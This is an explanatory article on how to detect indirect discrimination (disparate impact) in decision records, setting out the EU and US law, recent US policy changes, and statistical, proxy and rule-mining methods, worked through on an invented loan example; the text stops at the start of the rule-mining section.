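# Detecting indirect discrimination in data: statistical tests, classification rules and causal models compared

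## What indirect discrimination is and what a dataset can show of it

Indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, an employer who hires only people at least six feet tall applies the same rule to everyone but rejects far more women than men. Direct discrimination, or disparate treatment in US law, is less favourable treatment because of a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination.

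Investigators can sometimes find direct discrimination in a memo or a remark, but indirect discrimination seldom leaves such evidence, because nobody needs to have intended or noticed it. It becomes visible only across many decisions, so investigators look for it in records of loans, hiring or benefits, using three families of methods. Statistical tests check whether outcomes differ between groups. Classification rules, statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then this decision", let an analyst search the records for conditions under which a group fares badly. Causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from cause to effect, let an analyst trace how group membership affects the decision.

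### The legal definitions

The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers work, education, social protection and access to goods and services, including housing. Article 2 defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination has no such general defence, only narrow exceptions such as a genuine occupational requirement.

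American law reached a similar position through the courts. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina power station where Duke Power had kept Black employees in the lowest-paid department. The company required a high-school diploma for work in any other department, and it added two aptitude tests on 2 July 1965, the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination took effect. The Court did not dispute that the company had acted without discriminatory intent, but it ruled against Duke Power because the requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. It held that Title VII, the part of the act that governs employment, prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

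The Court's figures on racial disparity came from outside the company. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 18% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two tests. So in the founding case of disparate impact, the Court found unequal outcomes without comparing the company's own decisions by race, a comparison that most of the methods described below require.

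Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a briefing for legislators, describes how a claim proceeds. A statistical disparity alone is not enough, because the plaintiff must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a substantial difference in outcomes. Agencies have used numerical thresholds such as the four-fifths rule to judge whether a difference is substantial. The defendant must then justify the practice, which in employment means showing that it is job related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by proving that a less discriminatory policy would meet the same need. For example, if the six-foot rule exists so that stockroom workers can reach the shelves, rejected applicants can argue that step stools would do the same.

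Records of past decisions are mainly relevant to the plaintiff's opening case. They can show that outcomes differ and, with further assumptions, which practice causes the difference. They rarely show whether the practice is justified. If a shop sets a minimum height for shelf stockers, for example, its hiring log won't show whether taller workers stock shelves faster or whether step stools would work as well as the height rule.

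### Where US law stands in December 2026

Since April 2025 the federal government has been dismantling its own enforcement of disparate-impact law. In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to deprioritise such cases and revoked presidential approval of some of the regulations behind them. But an executive order cannot amend a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, and the legal position now varies by field. As the Congressional Research Service notes, private parties can still sue where courts have firmly established the doctrine, as they have under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act.

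In the long-running dispute behind the order, supporters of disparate-impact liability argue that it exposes hidden motives and removes the lasting effects of past discrimination. Critics answer that decision-makers cannot always foresee which policies will produce a disparity, may have had no part in the social conditions that cause it, and may start deciding by race to avoid lawsuits. The Supreme Court addressed the last concern in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), after the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because Black and Hispanic candidates had disproportionately failed it. The Court sided with white firefighters who had passed, holding that an employer may take such a step only with "a strong basis in evidence" of an unjustified disparate impact. Sound detection methods therefore matter both to employers who want to correct a practice and to people suing over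 it.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing the test and declaring that there is no disparate-impact liability under the act. The bureau had received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on 21 July, and the parties will be filing briefs until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog that predicts the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court.

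In employment, the statute itself provides for disparate-impact claims, and the dispute is now over what a plaintiff must prove. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on hiring tests are unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the opinion reads the law as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a requirement is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, while the plaintiff would have to prove that the requirement itself, and no outside factor, caused the disparity. The opinion does not bind the courts, but if they adopted it, they would give less weight to a gap in outcomes and much more to evidence of its cause.

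By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, an item on a British business site, reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to withdraw them, leaving liability under Title VII in place. That report is weak evidence for so large a change, and NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), which covers the commission's meeting that day, does not mention the vote. NPR describes a different 2–1 vote, which ended the yearly reports that large companies had filed since 1966 on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that investigators can still subpoena such figures. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted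 against, said that erasing the data would make discrimination harder to prove.

The doctrine has weakened most in programmes that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race or national origin in these programmes, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate-impact suits under it. After that, the doctrine applied to these programmes only through the agencies' own regulations. The Justice Department rescinded its provisions on 9 December 2025, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* records. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July. In schools, the standard had mainly affected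 discipline, Ma wrote in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), because Black students are more likely to be suspended and expelled. Once a department has dropped its regulation, there is no obvious federal route for a Title VI complaint about the unintended effects of a grantee's policy.

In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its disparate-impact regulation. People could still bring disparate-impact claims after the repeal, because the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. However, Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that the claims could become harder to enforce because only the courts would be left to interpret the law.

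### The loan example

A neutral rule can produce unequal outcomes, as in this invented example. A bank has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B, the protected group. Each applicant lives in either the North or the South of the city and has either a high or a low income. In A, 80% live in the North and 60% have a high income. In B, the figures are 20% and 40%. Within each group, neighbourhood and income are independent, so 500 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 240 people in A live in the North and have a high income. The bank's staff approve applicants at a rate that depends only on neighbourhood and income, without consulting group membership.

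| Neighbourhood and income | Approval rate | Applicants in A | Approved in A | Applicants in B | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, high | 80% | 240 | 192 | 40 | 32 |
| North, low | 50% | 160 | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| South, high | 50% | 60 | 30 | 160 | 80 |
| South, low | 20% | 40 | 8 | 240 | 48 |
| All | 50% | 500 | 310 (62%) | 500 | 190 (38%) |

Applicants in the same row of the table have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but the bank approves 62% of A and 38% of B. The outcome gap, which is the favourable-decision rate of the better-treated group minus that of the protected group, is therefore 24 percentage points. It arises entirely because the two groups are distributed differently across the rows, with almost half of A in the top row and almost half of B in the bottom one.

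A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute. Neighbourhood and income are both proxies here, since 80% of applicants in the North and 60% of high-income applicants belong to group A. Together they predict membership of A better than either does alone, because 240 of the 280 high-income applicants in the North, or 86%, belong to A.

A feature can be a proxy for group membership and still be lawful to use. The usual example is income, which may lawfully explain a difference in outcomes because it bears on whether a borrower can repay. Such a feature is called justified. A redlining feature, such as neighbourhood, is one through which group membership affects the decision without justification. The name comes from the American practice of refusing loans or insurance across whole districts where many Black people lived, which were marked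 in red on maps.

No algorithm could work out from this table which feature is a legitimate basis for lending decisions, because both have the same effect on approval. Living in the North raises an applicant's chance of approval by 30 percentage points at either level of income, and a high income raises it by 30 points in either neighbourhood. The distinction depends on law and knowledge of lending, and a bank might contest it, for instance by arguing that property in the South makes poorer security. The table could not settle that argument, because it has no column for repayment and omits anyone who expected a refusal and never applied.

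### Three meanings of "indirect"

Researchers who design detection methods took the word "indirect" from the law and have used it to mean three different things, which causes much of the disagreement between their results.

In work on statistical tests, indirect discrimination usually means unequal outcomes from a neutral rule. Michael Feldman and colleagues use the term "disparate impact" in this sense in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), which compares the rates at which two groups receive a favourable outcome. By that measure, the loan example raises a concern because the rates are 62% and 38%. This comparison corresponds to the first step of a legal claim. It doesn't consider whether the gap is justified, so it treats a gap due to income the same as a gap due to neighbourhood.

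*Discrimination-aware Data Mining* (2008), by Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, introduced the mining of classification rules to detect discrimination. It calls discrimination direct when the data record who belongs to the protected group, and indirect when that information is missing and the analyst has to link other features to the group using outside knowledge. Without its group columns, the loan example still shows that the bank approves 67% of applicants from the North and 33% from the South. These figures are evidence about group B only for someone who also knows, perhaps from a census, that four in five southern applicants belong to it.

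This usage departs furthest from the law. Under it, a bank that openly refused people for belonging to B could be classed as discriminating indirectly merely because someone had deleted the column recording group membership. Missing data on group membership is a real problem, however. US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask for an applicant's race, with exceptions such as mortgages, and the end of the EEOC's yearly reports will leave less such information about employers too.

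People who use causal graphs define indirect discrimination more narrowly than as a gap in outcomes. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2017), Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu use "indirect" only for the part of group membership's effect that reaches the decision through a redlining feature, which in the loan example is neighbourhood. The part that runs through income is a difference in outcomes but, on this view, not discrimination. The measure therefore takes justification into account, but someone has to decide beforehand which features are justified.

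Small changes to the loan example show how two methods that test for different meanings can disagree about the same table without either being wrong. Suppose the bank ignored neighbourhood and approved 65% of high-income applicants and 35% of the rest. Its approval rates would be 53% for A and 47% for B. A comparison of outcomes would still find a gap, although neighbourhood would have no effect on the bank's decisions. Now suppose the bank kept its original rule, but 80% of B and only 20% of A had high incomes. Both groups would have an approval rate of exactly 50%, so a comparison of outcomes would find no gap, although some members of B would still be refused loans because they lived in the South.

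### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

Some lawyers would object to calling all of this "indirect". In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British case, the council gave people of state pension age free entry to its swimming pool. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James swam free at 61 while her husband, also 61, had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination because the pension age itself differed by sex, even though the council had no wish to disadvantage men.

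Using a looser proxy can also be direct discrimination if the reason for using it is suspect. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a case where the proxy was a neighbourhood. An electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, where residents couldn't see them, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company gave tampering and illegal connections as its reason. The Court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. Otherwise, it could be indirect discrimination, which the company could justify only under strict conditions. The Court left the Bulgarian court to determine the facts.

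Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth extend this reasoning to software in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). They argue that lawyers have been too quick to treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, and that some of these systems discriminate directly. The classification matters because European law allows no general defence of justification for direct discrimination. In the loan example, neighbourhood matches group for 80% of applicants, well short of the exact match in *James*. Whether the bank's rule resembles the one in *CHEZ* depends on why the bank adopted it, which the dataset does not record.

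### Two public datasets

Lending and hiring records are mostly confidential, so researchers have repeatedly tested their methods on the same few public files. One of these, the Adult census dataset, covers 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey. It lists features such as age, education, occupation, race and sex, and records whether each person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Researchers treat the higher income as the favourable decision, although no single employer or official decided who earned it.

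The German credit data cover 1,000 applicants to a German bank, with 20 features for each, including savings, age and a combined code for sex and marital status. The data label 700 applicants as good credit risks and 300 as bad. Researchers use this label to stand in for the decision to lend, even though the file has known coding errors.

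## Statistical tests of unequal outcomes and proxy features

Statistics can help determine whether past decisions differ between groups and which features reveal an applicant's group. In the loan example, the first question involves comparing how often the bank approves applicants from groups A and B. The second matters because a bank that never records group membership may still act on a proxy for it. Answering one question does not answer the other, because a bank may hold data that reveal everyone's group without using them, and a gap in approval rates does not show which feature produced it.

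### Measuring the gap

The simplest measures need only four counts.

| Group | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 190 | 500 |
| B | 190 | 310 | 500 |

The outcome gap is again 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The outcome ratio is B's approval rate divided by A's, or 0.38 / 0.62 = 0.61. Equal treatment of the groups would give a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1.

The gap and the ratio can give very different impressions when favourable decisions are rare. If a bank approved 2% of A and 1% of B, the gap would be one percentage point, affecting one applicant in a hundred, but the ratio would be 0.5, meaning that members of B were half as likely to get a loan. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals. The same bank would refuse 98% of A and 99% of B, which gives a ratio close to 1.

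### Ruling out chance

Even if both groups had the same underlying chance of a loan, their approval rates in any one year would differ a little by luck. The two-proportion z-test compares the observed gap with the differences that luck usually produces:

z = (a − b) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m) )

Here a and b are the approval rates of the two groups, n and m are the numbers of applicants in them, and p is the overall approval rate. In the loan example the denominator is 0.0316, so z = 0.24 / 0.0316 = 7.59. If the groups had equal chances of approval, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in about 5% of samples. Statisticians call a result outside that range significant at the 5% level. A value as extreme as 7.59 would occur by chance less than once in a trillion samples.

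The chi-square test reaches the same answer by comparing each count in the table with the count that equal approval rates would give:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

With an overall approval rate of 50%, the expected count in all four cells is 250. Each observed count differs from this by 60, so each cell contributes 60² / 250 = 14.4 and the chi-square statistic is 57.6. For two groups and two outcomes, chi-square is the square of z, and the 5% threshold is 1.96², or 3.84. Unlike the z-test, the chi-square test can compare several groups at once, but a significant result then shows only that at least one group's rate differs. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) lists further tests for numeric outcomes such as interest rates.

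Because the groups are the same size and the bank approves half of all applicants, chi-square in this example equals the number of applicants times the square of the gap. With the same rates among only 50 applicants, it would be 50 × 0.24² = 2.88, which is not significant at the 5% level. Those rates are not exactly possible with 25 people per group, since 62% of 25 is 15.5, but the nearest possible tables show that one loan can decide whether the result is significant. If the bank approved 16 people in A and 9 in B, chi-square would be 3.92, just above the threshold. If one of A's loans went to a member of B instead, chi-square would fall to 2.00.

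Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a difference. Suppose a lender had a million applicants, half from group A and half from group B, and approved 50.25% of A and 49.75% of B. Chi-square would be 25, far above the usual threshold for significance, but the outcome ratio would be 0.99 and group would make little difference to an applicant's chance of approval.

A result below the threshold also does not show that discrimination is absent. If the bank's underlying approval rates really were 62% and 38%, a sample of 25 people from each group would fail to reach significance more often than not. A gap can also be zero because two effects cancel, as in the variant of the loan example where members of B had higher incomes but still lost loans because they lived in the South.

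Žliobaitė gives both warnings, but also writes that if the test rejects equal rates, "then discrimination is present". That follows only if every difference in outcomes counts as discrimination. The test can rule out chance as the explanation, but a bank that lent strictly by income could also produce a significant gap.

### Comparing like with like

If income is a justified feature, the relevant comparison is between applicants with similar incomes.

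| Income | Approved in A | Approved in B | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 222 of 300 (74%) | 112 of 200 (56%) | 0.18 |
| Low | 88 of 200 (44%) | 78 of 300 (26%) | 0.18 |

At each income level the gap is 0.18, so the difference in incomes accounts for 0.06 of the original 0.24. Conditional measures compare people within such subgroups. They need more data than a simple comparison because each subgroup contains fewer people. Each income level alone gives a chi-square of 17.5, which is still significant, but in the 50-applicant version it would be below 1.

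In 2013 Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders turned this comparison into a single number, the "unexplained difference". They first work out how large a gap the justified feature would produce if the bank approved both groups at the same rate within each income level. For that common rate they recommend the average of the two groups' actual rates, which is 65% for high incomes and 35% for low ones. Since 60% of A and 40% of B have high incomes, the explained part is

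0.65 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 0.35 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.06

and the unexplained difference is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18.

The result depends on the choice of common rate. Using the bank's overall approval rate at each income level instead, 66.8% for high incomes and 33.2% for low ones, would attribute 0.067 of the gap to income and understate what remains. This is because most high-income applicants belong to A, the favoured group, so their overall rate already includes some of A's advantage. Any single number can also hide opposite differences: if B did worse than A at low incomes and better at high ones, the two could cancel out.

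Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, adapt the idea for European courts under the name "conditional demographic disparity". They compare the protected group's share of each outcome among people with the same attribute R, such as a high income. A_R is the group's share of those who got the favourable decision, and D_R is its share of those who did not. There is a disparity if D_R is larger than A_R. In the loan example, B makes up 34% of the high-income applicants whom the bank approved and 53% of those it refused. For low incomes the shares are 47% and 66%. Wachter and colleagues then average the shares across income levels, weighted by the number of applicants at each, which gives 40% for approvals and 60% for refusals.

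The two approaches agree on when there is no disparity. If group B makes up the same share of approved and refused applicants at a given income level, the bank approves both groups at the same rate at that level. Wachter and colleagues include a short proof.

They want these figures presented to judges as a description, without a significance test or a verdict, because even tiny differences become statistically significant in systems that affect millions of people. They also cite legal experts' long-standing fear of a "battle of numbers" won by whichever side can afford better statisticians. The drawback of omitting the test is that the same percentages would look just as striking in a bank with 50 applicants, where they could easily be due to chance.

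With either measure, an analyst must still choose which features to hold constant. The same is true of regression, which estimates the effects of several features at once. In the loan example, a linear regression on group alone gives members of B a disadvantage of 0.24, and adding income reduces it to 0.18. Adding neighbourhood as well reduces it to zero, because the bank uses only those two features to decide.

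Analysts who use propensity scores can end up controlling for a redlining feature without deciding to. In the version Žliobaitė describes, they predict each person's group from the other features, sort people into five bands by that prediction, and compare outcomes within each band. This saves them from comparing people feature by feature, but a redlining feature is often one of the best predictors of group membership. In the loan example, if the prediction used both neighbourhood and income, the four combinations of those features would fall into four separate bands. The groups have equal approval rates within each band, so the analyst would find no disparity.

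### How large a difference the law requires

The best-known numerical threshold is the American four-fifths rule, which counts it as evidence of adverse impact if a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Four federal bodies, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The rule concerns employment, but researchers use it well beyond hiring. The bank in the loan example would fail it with a ratio of 0.61. If it lent by income alone, approving 53% of A and 47% of B, it would pass with a ratio of 0.89.

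A fixed ratio does not account for the number of people involved. An employer who hired 15 of 25 applicants from one group and 10 of 25 from another would fail with a ratio of 0.67, although chance could easily explain the difference. The lender with a million applicants would pass even though its difference could not be due to chance. Either method can mislead when used alone, because the rule measures the size of a difference and the chi-square test measures the strength of the evidence for it.

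The federal government has a more fundamental objection to the rule, which belongs to the guidelines that the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared unconstitutional in a June opinion. Announcing the opinion, the Justice Department said that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. For instance, an employer worried about a ratio of 0.75 could hire by race to raise it to 0.8, although a low ratio alone never made an employer liable.

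Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the federal civil service, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations effective 31 July, though NT Lakis notes that agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to take final action in November, with the withdrawal taking effect in January 2027. The commission says this would not change how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. If the EEOC has now voted to withdraw them, as TrustList reports, people suing under Title VII will lack an agreed benchmark for what counts as a substantial difference.

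European law has never had a fixed threshold. Wachter and colleagues found that the EU's Court of Justice and national courts usually rely on phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more". The percentages the Court of Justice has relied on have mostly been high. It found apparent discrimination, which the other side then had to justify, in cases where women made up 80%, 87% and 87.9% of the people a rule disadvantaged. In another case an Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought 60% would probably be too low. The Court has said that a smaller disparity may be enough if it persists over a long period.

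These percentages describe the make-up of the disadvantaged group, which depends partly on how many women and men there are overall. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court said it was better to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot meet a requirement with the same proportions for women. The case concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. The Court noted that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified, and did not consider the difference large enough. The ratio of those rates is 0.89, which would also pass the four-fifths rule. But 31.1% of women failed to qualify, compared with 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to lack protection.

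Courts have often not followed the method. In *Gerster*, for example, the Court considered only that 87% of part-time workers in the Bavarian civil service were women. Wachter and colleagues argue that looking only at the disadvantaged group is especially risky for minorities, who may never make up most of any such group. Suppose the bank in the loan example had 900 applicants from A and 100 from B, with the same approval rates as before. B would make up 15% of the people it refused, which might seem unremarkable, but only 6% of those it approved.

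Wachter and colleagues want more consistent evidence, but they do not want a European equivalent of the four-fifths rule. They defend the courts' flexibility as intentional, because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm and the people affected. Software developers who wrote a threshold into their systems would be making a decision that belongs to judges.

### Choosing between the measures

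When Žliobaitė's survey appeared in 2015, researchers often proposed a new measure of discrimination with each new algorithm, which made their results hard to compare. The survey sorted these measures into four types. Statistical tests, "absolute" measures such as the outcome gap and ratio, and conditional measures describe groups. Structural measures estimate how many individuals suffer discrimination, typically by comparing each person with the most similar people in the data.

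Structural measures are mainly suited to direct discrimination and can miss redlining entirely. One such measure, consistency, checks whether similar people get the same decision. Žliobaitė gives the example of a city where all white residents live in one neighbourhood and all non-white residents in another, and a bank lends only in the white one. If location is the only feature, everyone gets the same decision as their nearest neighbours, so consistency is perfect even though the outcome gap is as large as it can be.

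In the survey, Žliobaitė also tested six absolute measures on artificial data. Žliobaitė gave 10,000 imaginary people random scores and random group membership, so the data began with no discrimination. To create 50% discrimination, for example, Žliobaitė took a random half of the people and reassigned their groups so that the better-treated group had all the highest scores in that half, then converted the scores into yes-or-no decisions at a chosen acceptance rate. Žliobaitė repeated this 100 times for each setting, varying the acceptance rate and the size of the protected group, and checked how well each measure recovered the amount of discrimination.

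The normalised difference did best. It divides the outcome gap by the largest gap possible given the acceptance rate and the sizes of the groups. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to the protected group and 90% of all applicants succeed. If everyone refused belonged to the protected group, that group's success rate would be 89% and the outcome gap would be 0.11. This is the largest gap possible, so the normalised difference would be 1. In the loan example the largest possible gap is 1, so normalising leaves the outcome gap of 0.24 unchanged.

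Ratios performed badly because they varied with the acceptance rate and group sizes, and when few people succeeded they could indicate severe discrimination in data that contained almost none. They are also asymmetric, since a ratio can only fall from 1 to 0 when the protected group does worse but can rise without limit when it does better. Žliobaitė recommended the normalised difference, or the plain outcome gap for balanced data, and advised against ratios altogether. With either recommended measure, analysts should first divide people into groups with similar qualifications.

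The experiment supports the warning about ratios better than it supports the winning measure. In data generated this way, the expected gap is the chosen share of discrimination times the largest possible gap, so dividing by the largest possible gap must recover that share. If the amount of discrimination were defined differently, for instance as a halving of the protected group's chances, a ratio would recover it best.

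Researchers still have not settled on one measure. AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) describes Uniform Bias, the percentage by which a group's success rate falls short of the overall rate. In the Adult dataset, about 11% of women and 31% of men earn more than $50,000, against 24% overall, so the Uniform Bias for women is roughly 55%. The developers of Uniform Bias object to the outcome ratio because the ratio can be identical for two datasets whose Uniform Bias is 1.5% and 75%.

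This objection is weaker than it sounds. Uniform Bias contains the same information as a ratio from Žliobaitė's survey, a group's success rate divided by the overall rate. If the ratio between the two groups' success rates is fixed, Uniform Bias varies only with their relative sizes. Suppose women succeeded a quarter as often as men. In a dataset with very few women, their Uniform Bias would be close to 75%, because the overall rate would be nearly the men's rate. In a dataset where 99.5% of people were women, it would be about 1.5%, because women would almost entirely determine the overall rate. It would be odd to conclude that the women in the second dataset faced hardly any discrimination.

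### Finding features that reveal the group

Analysts look for proxies by measuring how closely each feature is associated with group membership, without using the decision. They usually start with correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship. In the loan example, group membership has a correlation of 0.6 with neighbourhood and 0.2 with income.

Correlation can miss relationships that are not linear. Suppose everyone in group A had a middle income, while half of group B were poor and half were rich, with incomes equally far from the middle. The correlation between income and group would be zero, even though an applicant's income would be enough to identify their group with certainty.

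Mutual information avoids this problem. It measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = sum of p(x, y) × log₂[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of values, p(x, y) is the share of people with that combination, and the result is in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, or about an applicant's group when A and B are equally common. Learning that the applicant lives in the North makes A 80% likely, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. The same amount remains for an applicant from the South, so the mutual information between group and neighbourhood is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Between group and income it is 0.029 bits. Neighbourhood and income together provide 0.297 bits of information about group, slightly more than neighbourhood alone.

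In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) looked for features so closely tied to a protected attribute that using them could count as direct discrimination. They calculated the mutual information between features and protected attributes in the Adult dataset. The highest score for sex was 0.271, with "relationship", which records a person's place in the household. The highest for race was 0.094, with native country.

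The relationship feature scores 0.271 for sex, out of a maximum of 0.635 in this dataset when natural logarithms are used, so it removes about 43% of the uncertainty about a person's sex. Weerts and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, which makes the score look modest, but their counts give 0.271 only with natural logarithms. In bits, the score is 0.392, higher than that of neighbourhood in the loan example.

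Even the corrected score hides the most important pattern, as their counts show.

| Relationship | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |

The feature predicts sex almost perfectly for the 45% of people listed as a husband or wife, but much less well for most of the others. Mutual information averages over everyone, and Weerts and colleagues warn that such an average can miss a proxy that works for only part of a group. Their example is marital status as a proxy for sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples cannot marry. Almost all gay and lesbian people would appear as never married, but straight people could have any marital status, so the overall association would be limited. Weerts and colleagues recommend inspecting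 the full table of counts as well as the score.

The table can also mislead when the numbers are small. All 23 people in Adult who were born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 people are too few to establish a general link between country of birth and race. Weerts and colleagues also doubt that a court would accept the link, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

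Proxies made of several features are harder to find. For instance, if a boys' school started admitting girls in a certain year, neither attendance nor age alone would reveal much about a person's sex, but a former pupil above a certain age would have to be a man. An analyst could search combinations of features for such proxies, but the more combinations they try, the more will look like proxies by chance.

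A strong proxy is evidence of discrimination only if someone uses it in the decision. Weerts and colleagues distinguish how well a feature reveals group membership from whether the decision uses it. They suggest testing for use by changing the feature and checking whether the decision changes, which requires access to the system that makes the decisions. If the bank lent on income alone, neighbourhood would still carry 0.278 bits of information about group membership in its records, but changing an applicant's neighbourhood from South to North would not change the decision.

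### An automated set of tests

Criado, Ferrer and Such (2020), in *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination*, combined tests for both questions in a program for people without statistical training. The user supplies a dataset of decisions and lists the protected attributes, the features that the decision-maker used, and any exceptions. An exception might allow a lender to take age into account, for example. The program then makes three checks:

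1. It looks for protected attributes among the features that the decision-maker used.
2. It looks for features that reveal a protected attribute, using mutual information rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In their experiments, Criado and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6.
3. For each group and each possible outcome, it divides the group's rate by the highest rate of any group. It reports a violation if the result is below 0.8 and a chi-square test gives a probability below 5%.

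If the program finds a problem in either of the first two checks but no unequal outcomes for that attribute in the third, it labels the problem "inconsequential". Its final report also lists the exceptions and the ratio the user allowed, so readers can see the assumptions behind the result.

On the Adult dataset, the program found that women, Black people and people born in Nicaragua were disproportionately unlikely to earn more than 50,000 dollars. It also found that married people were disproportionately unlikely to earn less, because it examines unfavourable outcomes in the same way as favourable ones. On the German credit data, it found only that foreign workers were disproportionately unlikely to count as good credit risks. Criado and colleagues exempted age in both cases and grouped numeric features into categories, a step that can itself change the results.

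All these findings came from the third check, and the 0.6 threshold makes the second check very hard to trigger. In the loan example, neighbourhood scores 0.278, so the second check would not flag it. A feature that divided the applicants evenly would have to match group membership for about 92% of them to reach 0.6. In the Adult dataset, relationship would score less than 0.3 as a proxy for sex, even though it has categories for husbands and wives. The program never tested relationship as a proxy because Criado and colleagues had classed it as a protected attribute.

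The third check has the opposite problem for attributes with many values. It compares each country of birth with the one that has the highest rate, which may be high by chance if few people in the data were born there. The program also runs a separate test for every group and outcome. At the 5% level, about one test in twenty would be significant even if there were no real differences, and Criado and colleagues describe no correction for this.

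Exceptions also cannot separate the justified part of a gap from the rest, because they do not compare people in similar circumstances. In the loan example, the program would report a violation because the outcome ratio is 0.61 and the difference is significant. A user who thought that income justified part of the gap could only leave the violation in place or exempt group B's low approval rate. Exempting it would remove from the report both the 0.06 that income explains and the 0.18 that it does not.

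## Classification rules mined from past decisions

A statistical test can only check a comparison an analyst has already thought of. If a bank treats men and women alike overall but refuses most older women who want car loans, comparing all men with all women will not reveal it. Rule mining automatically searches a table of past decisions for such combinations of characteristics. In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010) present a fuller version of their 2008 method, with more experiments.

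### How rule mining works

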